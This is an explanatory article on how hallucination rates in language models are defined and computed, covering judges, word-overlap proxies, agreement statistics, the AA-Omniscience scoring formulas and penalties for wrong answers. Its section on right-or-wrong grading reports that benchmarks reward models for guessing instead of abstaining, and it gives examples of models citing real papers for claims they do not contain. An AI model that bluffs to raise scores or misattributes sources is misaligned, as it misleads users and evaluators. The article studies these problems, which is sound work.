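# Measuring hallucination in language models: proxy metrics, claim-level judging and judges who cannot see the source

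## What a hallucination measurement consists of

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write by predicting likely text, which is not always true. A model *hallucinates* when it states as fact something that is false or that isn't supported by the material it was supposed to rely on. A *hallucination rate* is the share of a model's output in which this happens.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal et al., 2025) traces the term "hallucination" to machine translation research, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any passage that the source article did not support, even a true one. As models became more capable, it came to cover false statements about the world. All three meanings are still in use, so a reported "hallucination rate" may be based on any of them.

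Two measurements from late 2025 gave very different hallucination rates for the same models. On a leaderboard run by Vectara, a company that sells hallucination-detection software, OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 both had rates above 10%. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025) reported 81% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting and 64% for Grok 4. Vectara asked the models to summarise articles, while Jackson and colleagues asked them hard factual questions without documents or search tools. The difficulty of the tasks probably explains much of the gap, but the two teams also used different methods at every step between the model's output and the final percentage.

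### Five choices

Measuring hallucination requires choosing a target (what counts as a hallucination), a unit (what receives a verdict), the evidence the judge sees, a rule for reaching the verdict, and a way of turning verdicts into a rate. The judge can be a language model, another program or a person.

| Choice | Vectara | Jackson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Faithfulness to the article | Factual correctness |
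| Unit | The whole summary | The whole short answer |
| Evidence | The article | A reference answer stored with the question |
| Verdict rule | A detection program's score, from 0 to 1, falls below 0.5 | A grading model classes the answer as incorrect, not as correct, partially correct or not attempted |
| Rate | Hallucinated summaries divided by summaries written; refusals do not count | Incorrect answers divided by all answers that were not fully correct, abstentions included |

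The meaning of a hallucination score depends most on the target. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and is asked where Holmes lives. It replies that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher in open-domain question answering, where questions come without a passage, might not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues want every benchmark to specify which facts count as true, which of those facts the model can see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict.

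The unit of measurement matters because a response usually contains several claims, and one incorrect claim can make the whole response count as incorrect. OpenAI measured the same ChatGPT traffic by claim and by response. For its o3 model, 12.7% of claims were incorrect, while 22.0% of responses contained at least one major incorrect claim.

A judge may see only the output, or may also get a short reference answer, the document the output should be based on, or access to the web. Which evidence is suitable depends on the target. A judge cannot check faithfulness to an article without the article, and a one-word reference answer provides little evidence of whether a long response is true.

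The verdict rule matters in hard cases, such as a claim that the evidence neither confirms nor refutes. Liu and colleagues label such claims "unknown" and count a hallucination only where a claim is false. Their example is a model that invents a population for Freedonia, the imaginary country in a Marx Brothers film. Under a stricter rule, the invented figure would count as a hallucination. Quoted errors are also hard to classify. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) examines a test in which several models worked together. The people running it wanted to count false assertions, but the judge flagged any statement incompatible with the truth, so a model that reported a teammate's mistake was itself charged with a hallucination. The miscounting varied with the condition under test, so it biased the comparison as well as adding noise.

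The last choice is mostly about what goes in the denominator, and the main difficulty is abstentions, responses in which the model declines to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and got 26% wrong, while the older o4-mini abstained on 1% and got 75% wrong. The same answers and verdicts give different error rates depending on the denominator. As a share of all questions, the rates are 26% and 75%. As a share of the questions each model attempted, they are about 54% and 76%. With the denominator that Jackson and colleagues use, which leaves out only the correct answers, they are about 33% and 99%.

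### Faithfulness and factual correctness

In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) expressed the two main targets as formulas before testing automatic labels against 900 answers they had labelled by hand. Let $a$ be a model's answer, $c$ one of the claims in it, and $R$ the set of a dataset's reference answers to the question. $R \models c$ means that $R$ gives sufficient evidence for $c$, and $R \models \neg c$ means that $R$ contradicts $c$. In the formulas, a value of 1 means "hallucinated".

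$$y_{\text{faith}}(a,R)=1 \iff \exists\, c \in \text{claims}(a):\ R \not\models c$$

$$y_{\text{fact}}(a,R)=1 \iff \exists\, c \in \text{claims}(a):\ R \models \neg c \ \lor\ \big(\text{verifiable}(c) \land \neg\text{true}(c)\big)$$

Under faithfulness, an answer is hallucinated if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. Under factual correctness, it is hallucinated only if some claim contradicts the reference, or is a specific, checkable statement (a date, a name, a number) that is false. A claim that the reference does not address is therefore enough to make an answer hallucinated under faithfulness, but under factual correctness only if the claim is specific, checkable and false.

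Take a question that asks for the year of the Eiffel Tower's completion, with the reference answer "1889", and score four possible answers.

| Answer | Faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| "1889" | Sound | Sound |
| "1889, for the World's Fair in Paris" | Hallucinated | Sound |
| "1889, designed by Le Corbusier" | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| "1899" | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |

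The criteria give different verdicts only on the World's Fair. That detail is true, but the reference gives only a year, so a strict faithfulness judge has to flag it. The Le Corbusier answer fails both tests. It is unfaithful because the reference does not mention a designer. To mark it factually incorrect, the judge must also know, or look up, that Le Corbusier did not design the tower (he was born in 1887). The factual criterion is more lenient towards the model, but applying it requires knowledge that the reference does not contain.

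Both formulas apply to the whole answer, so an answer with the right year but the wrong architect still counts as hallucinated. Valjakka and colleagues class replies such as "I am not sure" as not hallucinated, however unhelpful they are, because they make no claim about the tower. In the second formula, "true" means only that a person following the team's instructions judged the claim correct. That person checked the reference first and then, if it did not settle the question, sources such as Wikipedia and web searches.

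Much of the literature describes the same gap by distinguishing *intrinsic* hallucinations, which contradict the source text, from *extrinsic* ones, which add something the source text cannot confirm. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) illustrates both with a question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. The answer "Charles Dickens" is an intrinsic hallucination. An answer that names the correct author but adds that she finished the manuscript in 1797 contains an extrinsic one, even though the addition may well be accurate.

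Neither target suits every purpose. Someone reading a summary of a contract wants to know what is in the contract, so a true fact from elsewhere is a defect. On a trivia question with a one-word reference, a model loses credit under the faithfulness criterion for saying anything more than that word. Valjakka and colleagues criticize only question-answering benchmarks that are intended to measure factual correctness but in practice apply the faithfulness criterion.

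### Consistency with training data

Some researchers use a third target. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as output inconsistent with what the model had access to, either in the prompt or in its training data, and treats truth about the world as a separate matter called factuality. Suppose a model's training data ends in September 2023 and a user asks it in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics took place. If it answers "Tokyo", it is wrong but has not hallucinated under this definition, because the answer is consistent with its training data. A true answer can also be a hallucination. If the prompt includes a document stating that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars, and the user asks where they took place according to the document, the answer "Paris" is a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

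Drawing the line here lets developers track the two problems separately. This may be useful because a model that abstains when it is unsure will hallucinate less without knowing any more, whereas giving it documents to consult adds knowledge. Bang and colleagues add that people can disagree about what is true, while a model's training data is in principle a fixed reference. A drawback of the definition is that it doesn't count a model's false statement as a hallucination if the statement appears anywhere in the training data.

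A bigger problem is that an outside evaluator can rarely look up what was in the training data. Bang and colleagues build questions from Wikipedia, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, accept the definition but object that in a long, open-ended answer a model may draw on something it learned elsewhere, so a conflict with a Wikipedia article does not show a conflict with the training data. Bang and colleagues largely avoid this objection in one test by asking about things that do not exist, so any confident description must be invented. Fan and colleagues instead make models cite their sources and have a judge fetch the cited texts to see whether they support each claim. That can be checked, but it seems closer to a test of faithfulness to a document the model chose than to a test of what the model learned in training, because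 a model could cite and correctly describe a real paper it never trained on.

(Bang and colleagues also redefine "extrinsic" to mean "inconsistent with the training data", so the word has at least two meanings in current papers.)

### Judges, proxies and how to check them

Careful human checking is slow, so most published rates come from a *proxy*, a quantity that is easy to compute and stands in for a checked judgement that a text contains a hallucination. One common proxy is the number of words an answer shares with the reference. This can give a false answer a high score. "Workers completed the Eiffel Tower in 1899" has the wrong year but shares six of its seven words with the correct sentence. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested six families of detection metrics on the output of 37 language models and found that they often failed to match human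 judgements. Using a language model as the judge, particularly GPT-4, worked best overall.

A language-model judge also needs checking. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) treats this as a question of construct validity, a term from psychological testing for whether an instrument measures what people claim it measures. A valid judge should change its verdict when, and only when, an edit changes whether the claim is true. The size of the edit does not determine this, since swapping two words can make a claim false and rewriting a whole paragraph can leave its truth unchanged.

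The usual way to check a judge is to compare its labels with people's labels on the same items. A *false positive* is a sound claim or answer that the judge marks as hallucinated. What counts as sound depends on what the benchmark measures. Flagging the World's Fair answer is a false positive if the benchmark measures factual correctness, but correct if it measures faithfulness.

Raw agreement can mislead when hallucinations are rare. If 10 of 100 answers are hallucinated, a judge that never flags anything agrees with the truth 90% of the time. A judge that catches 8 of the 10 hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 9 of the 90 good ones agrees only 89% of the time, so it scores lower even though it detects most of the hallucinations.

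*Balanced accuracy* corrects for this by averaging the share of bad items that the judge flags and the share of good items that it does not flag. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average. The judge that never flags anything also scores (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, and the other judge scores (0.8 + 0.9)/2 = 0.85.

*Cohen's kappa* measures agreement between two raters after allowing for the agreement that chance alone would produce. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label, then

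$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. In the example, the silent judge gets 0 and the useful one about 0.53. For comparison, two people who labelled 300 answers separately for Valjakka and colleagues agreed on 271 of them, or 90.3%. They would have agreed on about half by chance, and their kappa was 0.808.

Even a fairly good judge can distort a hallucination rate. The useful judge above flags 17 answers, so it would report a rate of 17% when the true rate is 10%, and more than half of its flags are false positives. Balanced accuracy and kappa don't show whether a judge flags too many answers or too few, so it helps to count false positives and missed hallucinations separately.

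### Two meanings of "source"

Papers on judging use "source" to mean either the document that a claim should rest on, such as an article to summarise or a set of retrieved passages, or the author of the claim, whether a person or a model. "Blind judge" and "source-blind" can therefore mean either that the judge cannot see the document or that the judge does not know who wrote the claim.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, call a judge blind when it does not see the material that the output had to respect. In *GeoArbiter* (2026), which concerns models that describe satellite images, "source-blinded" likewise means that the judge does not see certain records. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, instead use "blind condition" to mean that the model is not told who wrote the statement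 it is rating. They had four models rate 4,800 statements and varied what they told the models about each statement's author.

A judge who does not see the source document is *evidence-blind*, and one who does not know the text's author, meaning the model or person who wrote it, is *author-blind*. One judge can be both. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), the "blind judge" receives a question and a model's answer, with no reference material and nothing to identify the model. Evaluators hide the author because a name might sway the verdict and has no bearing on whether a claim is true. The source document usually does help to establish that, and a judge without it has to rely on general knowledge and on how plausible the text sounds. *GeoArbiter* hides it anyway, for an unusual reason. The model under test had read the same records as the judge, so a claim could pass merely because it repeated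 them.

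## How benchmarks turn answers into a hallucination rate

Short factual questions are the simplest to score. Each has one reference answer of a few words, and the model either answers or abstains. Benchmarks disagree mostly about how to score an abstention.

### Scoring in AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, which Jackson and colleagues built at the testing company Artificial Analysis, covers 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. An automated agent writes the questions from authoritative sources, then rewrites or discards any that are ambiguous or that depend on the wording of one document. For example, it clarified a question about which contract law case addressed remoteness of damage by specifying that the Privy Council decided the case in 2020. The team also tries the questions on models from many leading laboratories and uses the results to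 keep the set hard.

Models are told to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A grading model then classifies each response. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, while "25" is partially correct because it is accurate but not detailed enough. "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted.

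Let $c$, $i$, $p$ and $a$ be the numbers of correct, incorrect, partially correct and abstaining responses. The benchmark reports three figures:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a} \qquad \text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a} \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{i+p+a}$$

The net score (the "Omniscience Index" in the 2025 paper) runs from −100 to 100. A correct answer scores 1, an incorrect answer scores −1, and anything else scores 0. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to get right, not among all the answers it gives.

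A model can have a low hallucination rate and still give more wrong answers than right ones. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, had one of the lowest hallucination rates, 26%, but only 16% accuracy. It therefore got about 22 questions in 100 wrong (26% of the other 84), for a net score of about −6. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, reached 4.8.

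### Reading the current leaderboard

Scores have risen a great deal since then. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its Max setting, leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current leaderboard, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, so about 12 of every 100 answers are wrong. That leaves 9 questions on which the model abstained or was partly right. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 12/21, or 57%. (Rounding in the published figures allows anything from 51% to 63%.)

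Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4% on the same board, about a fourteenth of Fable's, but the gap in wrong answers is smaller. Argon gives between about one and four wrong answers per 100 questions, against Fable's twelve. The upper limit is about four because the 4% applies only to the questions Argon did not get right. The lower limit follows from its net score, which can be at most 64 because the third-highest score on the board is 64 and Argon is not in the top three. With so few wrong answers to subtract, its accuracy can be at most about 66%. That leaves at least 34 questions in 100 that it did not get right, and 4% of 34 is a little over one. Fable also gets at least 13 more questions per 100 right than Argon does.

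Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (September 2026) reports accuracy, hallucination rate and net score for Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the benchmark's older question set. These figures are enough to calculate how many wrong answers each model gave, which allows an exact comparison.

| Per 100 questions, version 1 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 63 |
| Wrong | about 7.5 | about 19 |
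| Partly correct or abstained | about 42.5 | about 18 |
| Hallucination rate | 15% | 51% |
| Net score | 42 | 43 |

The two models have nearly the same net score, although one has more than three times the hallucination rate of the other. Astra gives about 13 more correct answers and about 12 more wrong ones, which nearly cancel out in the net score. For someone looking up drug doses, the extra wrong answers would probably matter more than the extra correct ones.

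A model that knows very little can also have a low rate. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate on the current board, 8%. Going by its name, it has 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), which is tiny by current standards. Suppose such a model abstains on 90 questions out of 100, gets 2 right and gets 8 wrong. Its hallucination rate is 8/98, or about 8%, even though four in five of the answers it gave are false. In June 2026, another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate on the board Artificial Analysis then published, at 1%.

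The rate can also go up when a model improves. Suppose Fable learned the answer to one of the 9 questions on which it now abstains or is partly right. It would make no new mistakes, but its rate would rise from 12/21 to 12/20, or from 57% to 60%. This can also lower a model's score on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine benchmarks in which AA-Omniscience accuracy has a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. Fable currently gets about 7.9 + 2.14 = 10.04 index points from the two. After it learned the extra fact, this would drop to 8.0 + 2.0 = 10.0. The same change would raise the total for a model with Argon's version 1 results, because it has few wrong answers and a large denominator.

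Press coverage tends to omit the denominator. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) presents that figure, for another Google model, as how often the model hallucinates on factual questions, and sets it beside error rates for summarising articles. The 4.2% is a share of only the questions Carbon did not get right, so its share of all questions is lower. This misreading makes Carbon look only slightly worse than it is, but the same misreading of Fable's 57% would suggest that most of its answers are false, when about one in eight is.

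### What version 1.1 changed

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis cut the benchmark from 6,000 questions to 3,000. It removed questions that had become too easy to distinguish between models, along with all 600 that it had published with version 1. It also added new questions and fixed some that were ambiguous or had errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna now grades the answers, whereas the 2025 paper used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The company warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

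A model may have trained on published questions, which could inflate its score. Version 1.1 has a new public set, so Artificial Analysis compared net scores on public and private questions for 86 models at launch. The correlation was 0.991 and the average difference was 0.2 points, with the public questions slightly harder. Memorised answers did not seem to be inflating scores at that point.

Argon's hallucination rate was 15% on version 1 and is 4% on version 1.1. Dropping easy questions can't explain much of this fall. Questions that a model answered correctly don't count toward its hallucination rate, so removing them lowers its accuracy and net score but doesn't change the rate. The cause is more likely the new questions, the repaired ones, the grader or some change to Argon, which Google was still rolling out to selected users in September. Repairs could matter a lot for a model that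 rarely errs. Where the reference answer is wrong, a right answer counts as a hallucination. If Argon had only 7 or 8 wrong answers per 100 questions to begin with, two or three bad references per 100 would account for a large part of them.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks don't penalise wrong answers. In September 2025, Adam Kalai and three co-authors argued in OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is a main reason models still make things up.

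"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes some errors to the first stage of training, independently of benchmarks. In this stage, a model learns from a huge body of text, and some facts in that text, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model can only memorise them. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear there exactly once, the paper's analysis predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the text contains no errors. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the paper argues that it often fails to because developers tune their models to do well on tests, and the tests reward guessing.

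If a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", then abstaining always earns 0, while any answer with some chance of being right earns more than 0 on average. Abstaining is therefore never the best choice, whatever the model believes. Even a blind guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. When Kalai asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 to give his birthday only if it knew the date, it gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

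The same reasoning applies to leaderboards. If one model always signals when it is unsure and never hallucinates, and another is identical except that it guesses whenever it is unsure, the second will score higher on every right-or-wrong test. OpenAI researchers examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to score responses from 1 to 10, and its scoring guide suggests that "I don't know" may score below a passable answer containing a hallucination.

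Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers, as some national exams do or once did, among them India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. The size of the penalty determines how sure a model should be before it answers. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-k$. A model that is right with probability $q$ can expect

$$q \cdot 1 - (1-q)\cdot k$$

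from answering. This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, when

$$q > \frac{k}{1+k}.$$

If the test's designers want models to answer only above a confidence of $t$, they set $t = k/(1+k)$ and solve for the penalty:

$$k = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1, a threshold of 75% a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 90% a penalty of 9. The paper gives 2 for the 75% case, which seems to be a slip, since a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of about 67%. A threshold of zero gives no penalty, as in ordinary right-or-wrong grading. With a penalty of 1, the blind birthday guess has an expected score of about −0.99 points.

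The AA-Omniscience net score subtracts one point for a wrong answer, so $k = 1$ and $t = 0.5$. A model gains by answering whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. Jackson and colleagues took the idea of averaging such points from the SimpleQA paper and set the penalty equal to the reward.

The choice of penalty largely decides whether Argon or Astra scores higher. With no penalty, Astra leads by 63 to 50, and with a penalty of 1 they are level. A penalty of 3 would put Argon ahead by about 28 to 5, and a penalty of 9 would leave Argon at about −18 and Astra at about −110. These scores all come from the same answers, though, and the models might have answered fewer questions if they had been told that a mistake would lose them 9 points.

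### Objections, and who has adopted penalties

The OpenAI researchers want every question to include a confidence threshold and the penalty for a wrong answer, for example with an instruction to answer only if the model is more than 75% confident. If the threshold is hidden, cautious models and models that guess more each do well under some penalties and badly under others, and no model is best in general unless it is always correct. If the threshold is stated, one model can be best at every threshold by adjusting how often it abstains.

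AA-Omniscience adopts half of this proposal. It penalises mistakes and tells models that abstaining is better than a wrong answer, but it tells them to answer if "confident" without giving a numerical threshold. A model that takes this to mean 90% sure will abstain on many questions where answering would have been better for its net score. Some of the difference between Argon and Astra may come from how each interprets "confident".

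The researchers also propose adding penalties to mainstream benchmarks, including SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software. They worry that even a good separate hallucination test will have little influence when many other tests reward guessing. The Intelligence Index partly supports this concern. Its only direct measure of hallucination has a weight of 5%. HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard academic questions, has twice that weight. It asks models to state their confidence, but Artificial Analysis uses only the accuracy score.

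Not everyone wants wrong answers penalized in every task. When they launched AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues argued that models should never make up facts, but that in other work, such as coding a new feature, an attempt that might fail is still useful. This argument seems right when failures are easy to detect, but it is weaker for code that nobody tests. A programmer finds out within minutes if a patch fails its tests, whereas someone who reads a false date may never find out that it's wrong.

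Artificial Analysis takes another approach in Harvey LAB-AA, a test in which models produce legal documents. A document that contains a material hallucination gets zero, even if it meets every other criterion. An unfinished document also gets zero, so a model that is unsure loses nothing by trying, and the rule is therefore not a penalty in OpenAI's sense.

Penalties can also make abstaining look good. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that abstained on every question would have scored 0 and come fourth out of 36 in 2025. They considered this a minor problem because no model came close to doing so. The two lowest shares of questions attempted were 42% and 65%. The very small models with rates of 1% and 8% suggest that near-total abstention now happens in practice, but a score of 0 no longer ranks near the top because the best net score is now 67.

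A harder objection is that a penalty helps only if a model can tell when it is likely to be wrong. The OpenAI researchers suggest checking this by asking the same questions at several stated confidence thresholds and seeing whether the error rate falls as the threshold rises. They leave open whether existing models would pass. Their paper also argues from incentives and does not test whether developers who change the scoring go on to train a model that hallucinates less.

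Google's models show how much wrong answers can be reduced. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, from late 2025, had 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate on version 1, or about 40 wrong answers per 100 questions. Argon cut that to 7 or 8 with slightly lower accuracy, so nearly all the improvement came from abstaining. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank Argon below Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The scores don't show whether benchmarks that penalise wrong answers contributed to the change.

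### What other benchmarks count

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, sorts responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted. Its summary figure is an F-score, the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions the model got right and the percentage of attempted questions it got right. SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 of these questions that Google researchers released in 2025, uses the same measure.

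The F-score looks as though it punishes guessing, because wrong answers lower the second percentage. In fact it punishes guessing only mildly. If a model attempts $T$ of $N$ questions and gets $c$ right, the harmonic mean simplifies to

$$F = \frac{2c}{N+T}.$$

One more attempt adds 1 to the denominator and, with probability $q$, adds 2 to the numerator. On average this raises the score whenever $q > F/2$. A model with an F-score of 0.6 therefore gains by answering anything it is more than 30% sure of, and a model with a nearly perfect score needs only about 50% confidence. The threshold rises with the model's score, so weaker models have more reason to guess.

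HalluLens, the benchmark by Bang and colleagues that defines hallucination by reference to training data, has three tasks with different measures. In the first, models answer short questions drawn from Wikipedia, and the hallucination rate is the share of attempted answers that are wrong. The benchmark reports refusals separately, so readers can see whether a model with a low rate refused many questions. In the second, models write long answers, which the judge breaks into claims. The third asks about invented things, such as a medicine that does not exist, and counts how often the model describes them as real, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score.

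The FACTS suite, from Google DeepMind, combines four tests: recall without tools, answering with web search, questions about images, and faithfulness to a supplied document. Its headline figure is the average accuracy across the four. Subtracting that figure from 100 does not give a hallucination rate, because the remainder includes abstentions on factual questions and, in the document test, responses that fail because they don't properly address the request.

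The table applies several of these measures to the version 1 answers of Argon and Astra to show how much the results depend on the formula. It counts partly correct answers as unanswered.

| Measure | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 7.5% | 19% |
| Wrong answers as a share of attempted questions (HalluLens, short questions) | 13% | 23% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly (AA-Omniscience) | 15% | 51% |
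| F-score (SimpleQA, higher is better) | about 0.64 | about 0.69 |

Astra hallucinates about two and a half times as often as Argon by the first measure, less than twice as often by the second, and more than three times as often by the third, but it has the better F-score.

Real benchmarks are even harder to compare, because their questions differ too. Fan and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5 family has a hallucination rate of around 1% on LongFact, a test of long answers on well-documented topics, even without web search. On their own benchmark, HalluHard, which asks harder questions over several turns of conversation, GPT-5.2 has a rate of around 30% with web search. Both benchmarks count claims, whereas AA-Omniscience counts whole answers and gave GPT-5 a rate of 81%. These figures don't contradict each other, and no conversion factor would turn one into another.

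### SimpleQA with web search

Web search also changes what a benchmark measures. SimpleQA uses questions with a single, indisputable answer that does not change over time, which makes the answers easy to grade but also easy to look up. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-4o Search Preview, an OpenAI model with built-in search, reached 90% accuracy on it, and that GPT-5-thinking reached 95.1% with web search. SimpleQA's creators estimate that about 3% of its questions are faulty. Those questions could account for most of the 4.9 points that GPT-5-thinking missed, which would leave perhaps two points for distinguishing better models.

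SimpleQA is therefore close to useless for ranking models that can search. With search off, it can still test what a model remembers and whether it knows when to abstain. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on about half the questions and scored far below the maximum. Even with search, the OpenAI researchers note, right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing whenever the search finds no clear answer.

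Models still hallucinate often in longer answers, even with web search. In HalluHard, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of about 60% without search and about 30% with it, the lowest rate in the test. A common failure was to cite a real and relevant paper for something it does not contain. In one example from Fan and colleagues, the model cited the SimpleQA paper, with the correct details, for the claim that the benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge, although the benchmark's questions must have answers that stay the same over time.

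## Labels made from a short reference answer

Researchers also use reference answers to test *hallucination detectors*, programs that estimate how likely an answer is to be wrong without seeing the correct one. A detector could warn a chatbot's user about a doubtful answer when no reference is available. To test a detector, researchers usually have a model answer questions from a dataset, then apply an automatic rule that compares each answer with the reference and labels it correct or hallucinated. They score the detector on how well its estimates match those labels.

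People rarely check more than a sample of the labels, so the rule is a proxy. If it mislabels answers, every detector's score changes, and a detector can score well partly by predicting the rule's mistakes.

### How detectors work

Most detectors measure uncertainty, on the theory that a model is less sure of its words when it is making something up. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each one a probability. The simplest detector multiplies these probabilities together. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a three-token answer gets 0.73 and a twenty-token answer gets 0.12, so long answers look less certain even when the model is equally sure of each token. *Perplexity* averages over the $L$ tokens instead:

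$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p_i\right)$$

It equals 1 if the model was certain of every token, and 2 if it gave each token a probability of one half.

*Semantic entropy* requires several answers to the same question. An entailment model groups the answers that mean the same thing, and the detector measures how widely the probability is spread over the groups. If all ten answers are 1889, the entropy is 0. If the model is equally likely to answer 1889 or 1899, the entropy is about 0.69.

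Other detectors use the model's internal activations. *Eigenscore* measures how consistent the activations are across several answers, and *eRank* measures how many dimensions they spread over. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict from the activations whether an answer is correct. Its training labels often come from the same kind of automatic rule as its test labels, so a bad rule can distort both its training and its evaluation.

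The usual score for a detector is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen hallucinated one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

### Word overlap by hand

Many detector papers label answers with ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score that dates from 2004 and was meant for summaries. It uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. Suppose this sequence has $s$ words, the answer has $m$ and the reference has $n$. Precision is $s/m$, recall is $s/n$, and the usual score is their harmonic mean:

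$$F = \frac{2s}{m+n}$$

An answer counts as hallucinated if it scores below a threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5.

Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, give examples of a correct answer that fails this test and a wrong one that can pass. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replies "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference is "1813", so only one of the answer's twelve words matches. The answer scores 2/(12 + 1), or about 0.15, and counts as hallucinated at either threshold. For a question about the number of episodes in season 14 of *Grey's Anatomy*, the reference is "24 episodes" and the model says "23 episodes", which scores 2/(2 + 2) = 0.5. With a threshold of 0.3, this wrong answer counts as correct.

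"23 episodes" scores exactly 0.5, so with a threshold of 0.5 its label depends on whether a tie counts as correct. Valjakka and colleagues list the ROUGE-L rules of four earlier detector papers. One requires a score above 0.3, one requires at least 0.5, and two require a score above 0.5. "23 episodes" would therefore be labelled correct under the first two rules and hallucinated under the other two.

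Length is the bigger problem. If the reference is a single word, an answer of $m$ words that contains it scores $2/(m+1)$, so every correct answer of six or more words fails at a threshold of 0.3, and every one of four or more fails at 0.5. Janiak and colleagues found that penalising correct but wordy answers was ROUGE's most common error. ROUGE also gives no credit for a correct answer in different words, such as "Elevation" when the question is what a topographic map shows and the reference is "Relief".

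Using recall alone removes the length penalty. The answer about *Pride and Prejudice* has a recall of 1 and "23 episodes" has a recall of 0.5, so a rule that requires a recall of 1 labels both correctly. But a model could then pass by listing several guesses, such as "1811, 1812 or 1813".

The main alternative is to give a language model the question, the reference and the answer, and ask it whether the answer is correct. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that such a judge handles paraphrase better than word overlap does, but costs more to run and may have its own biases.

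### What happens when the labels change

Janiak and colleagues labelled the same answers with both ROUGE-L, at a threshold of 0.3, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as judge. The answers came from two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which answered about 11,600 questions from three datasets.

The hallucination rate depended heavily on how the answers were labelled. On NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries, ROUGE-L labelled 92% of Mistral's answers as hallucinated and GPT-4o mini labelled 61%. The team then added five sample questions with short answers, such as "Paris" and "Seven", to the prompt. The rate fell to 79% under ROUGE-L but rose slightly, to 64%, under GPT-4o mini. Someone using ROUGE-L would have concluded that the samples made Mistral more accurate, when they had mostly made its answers shorter.

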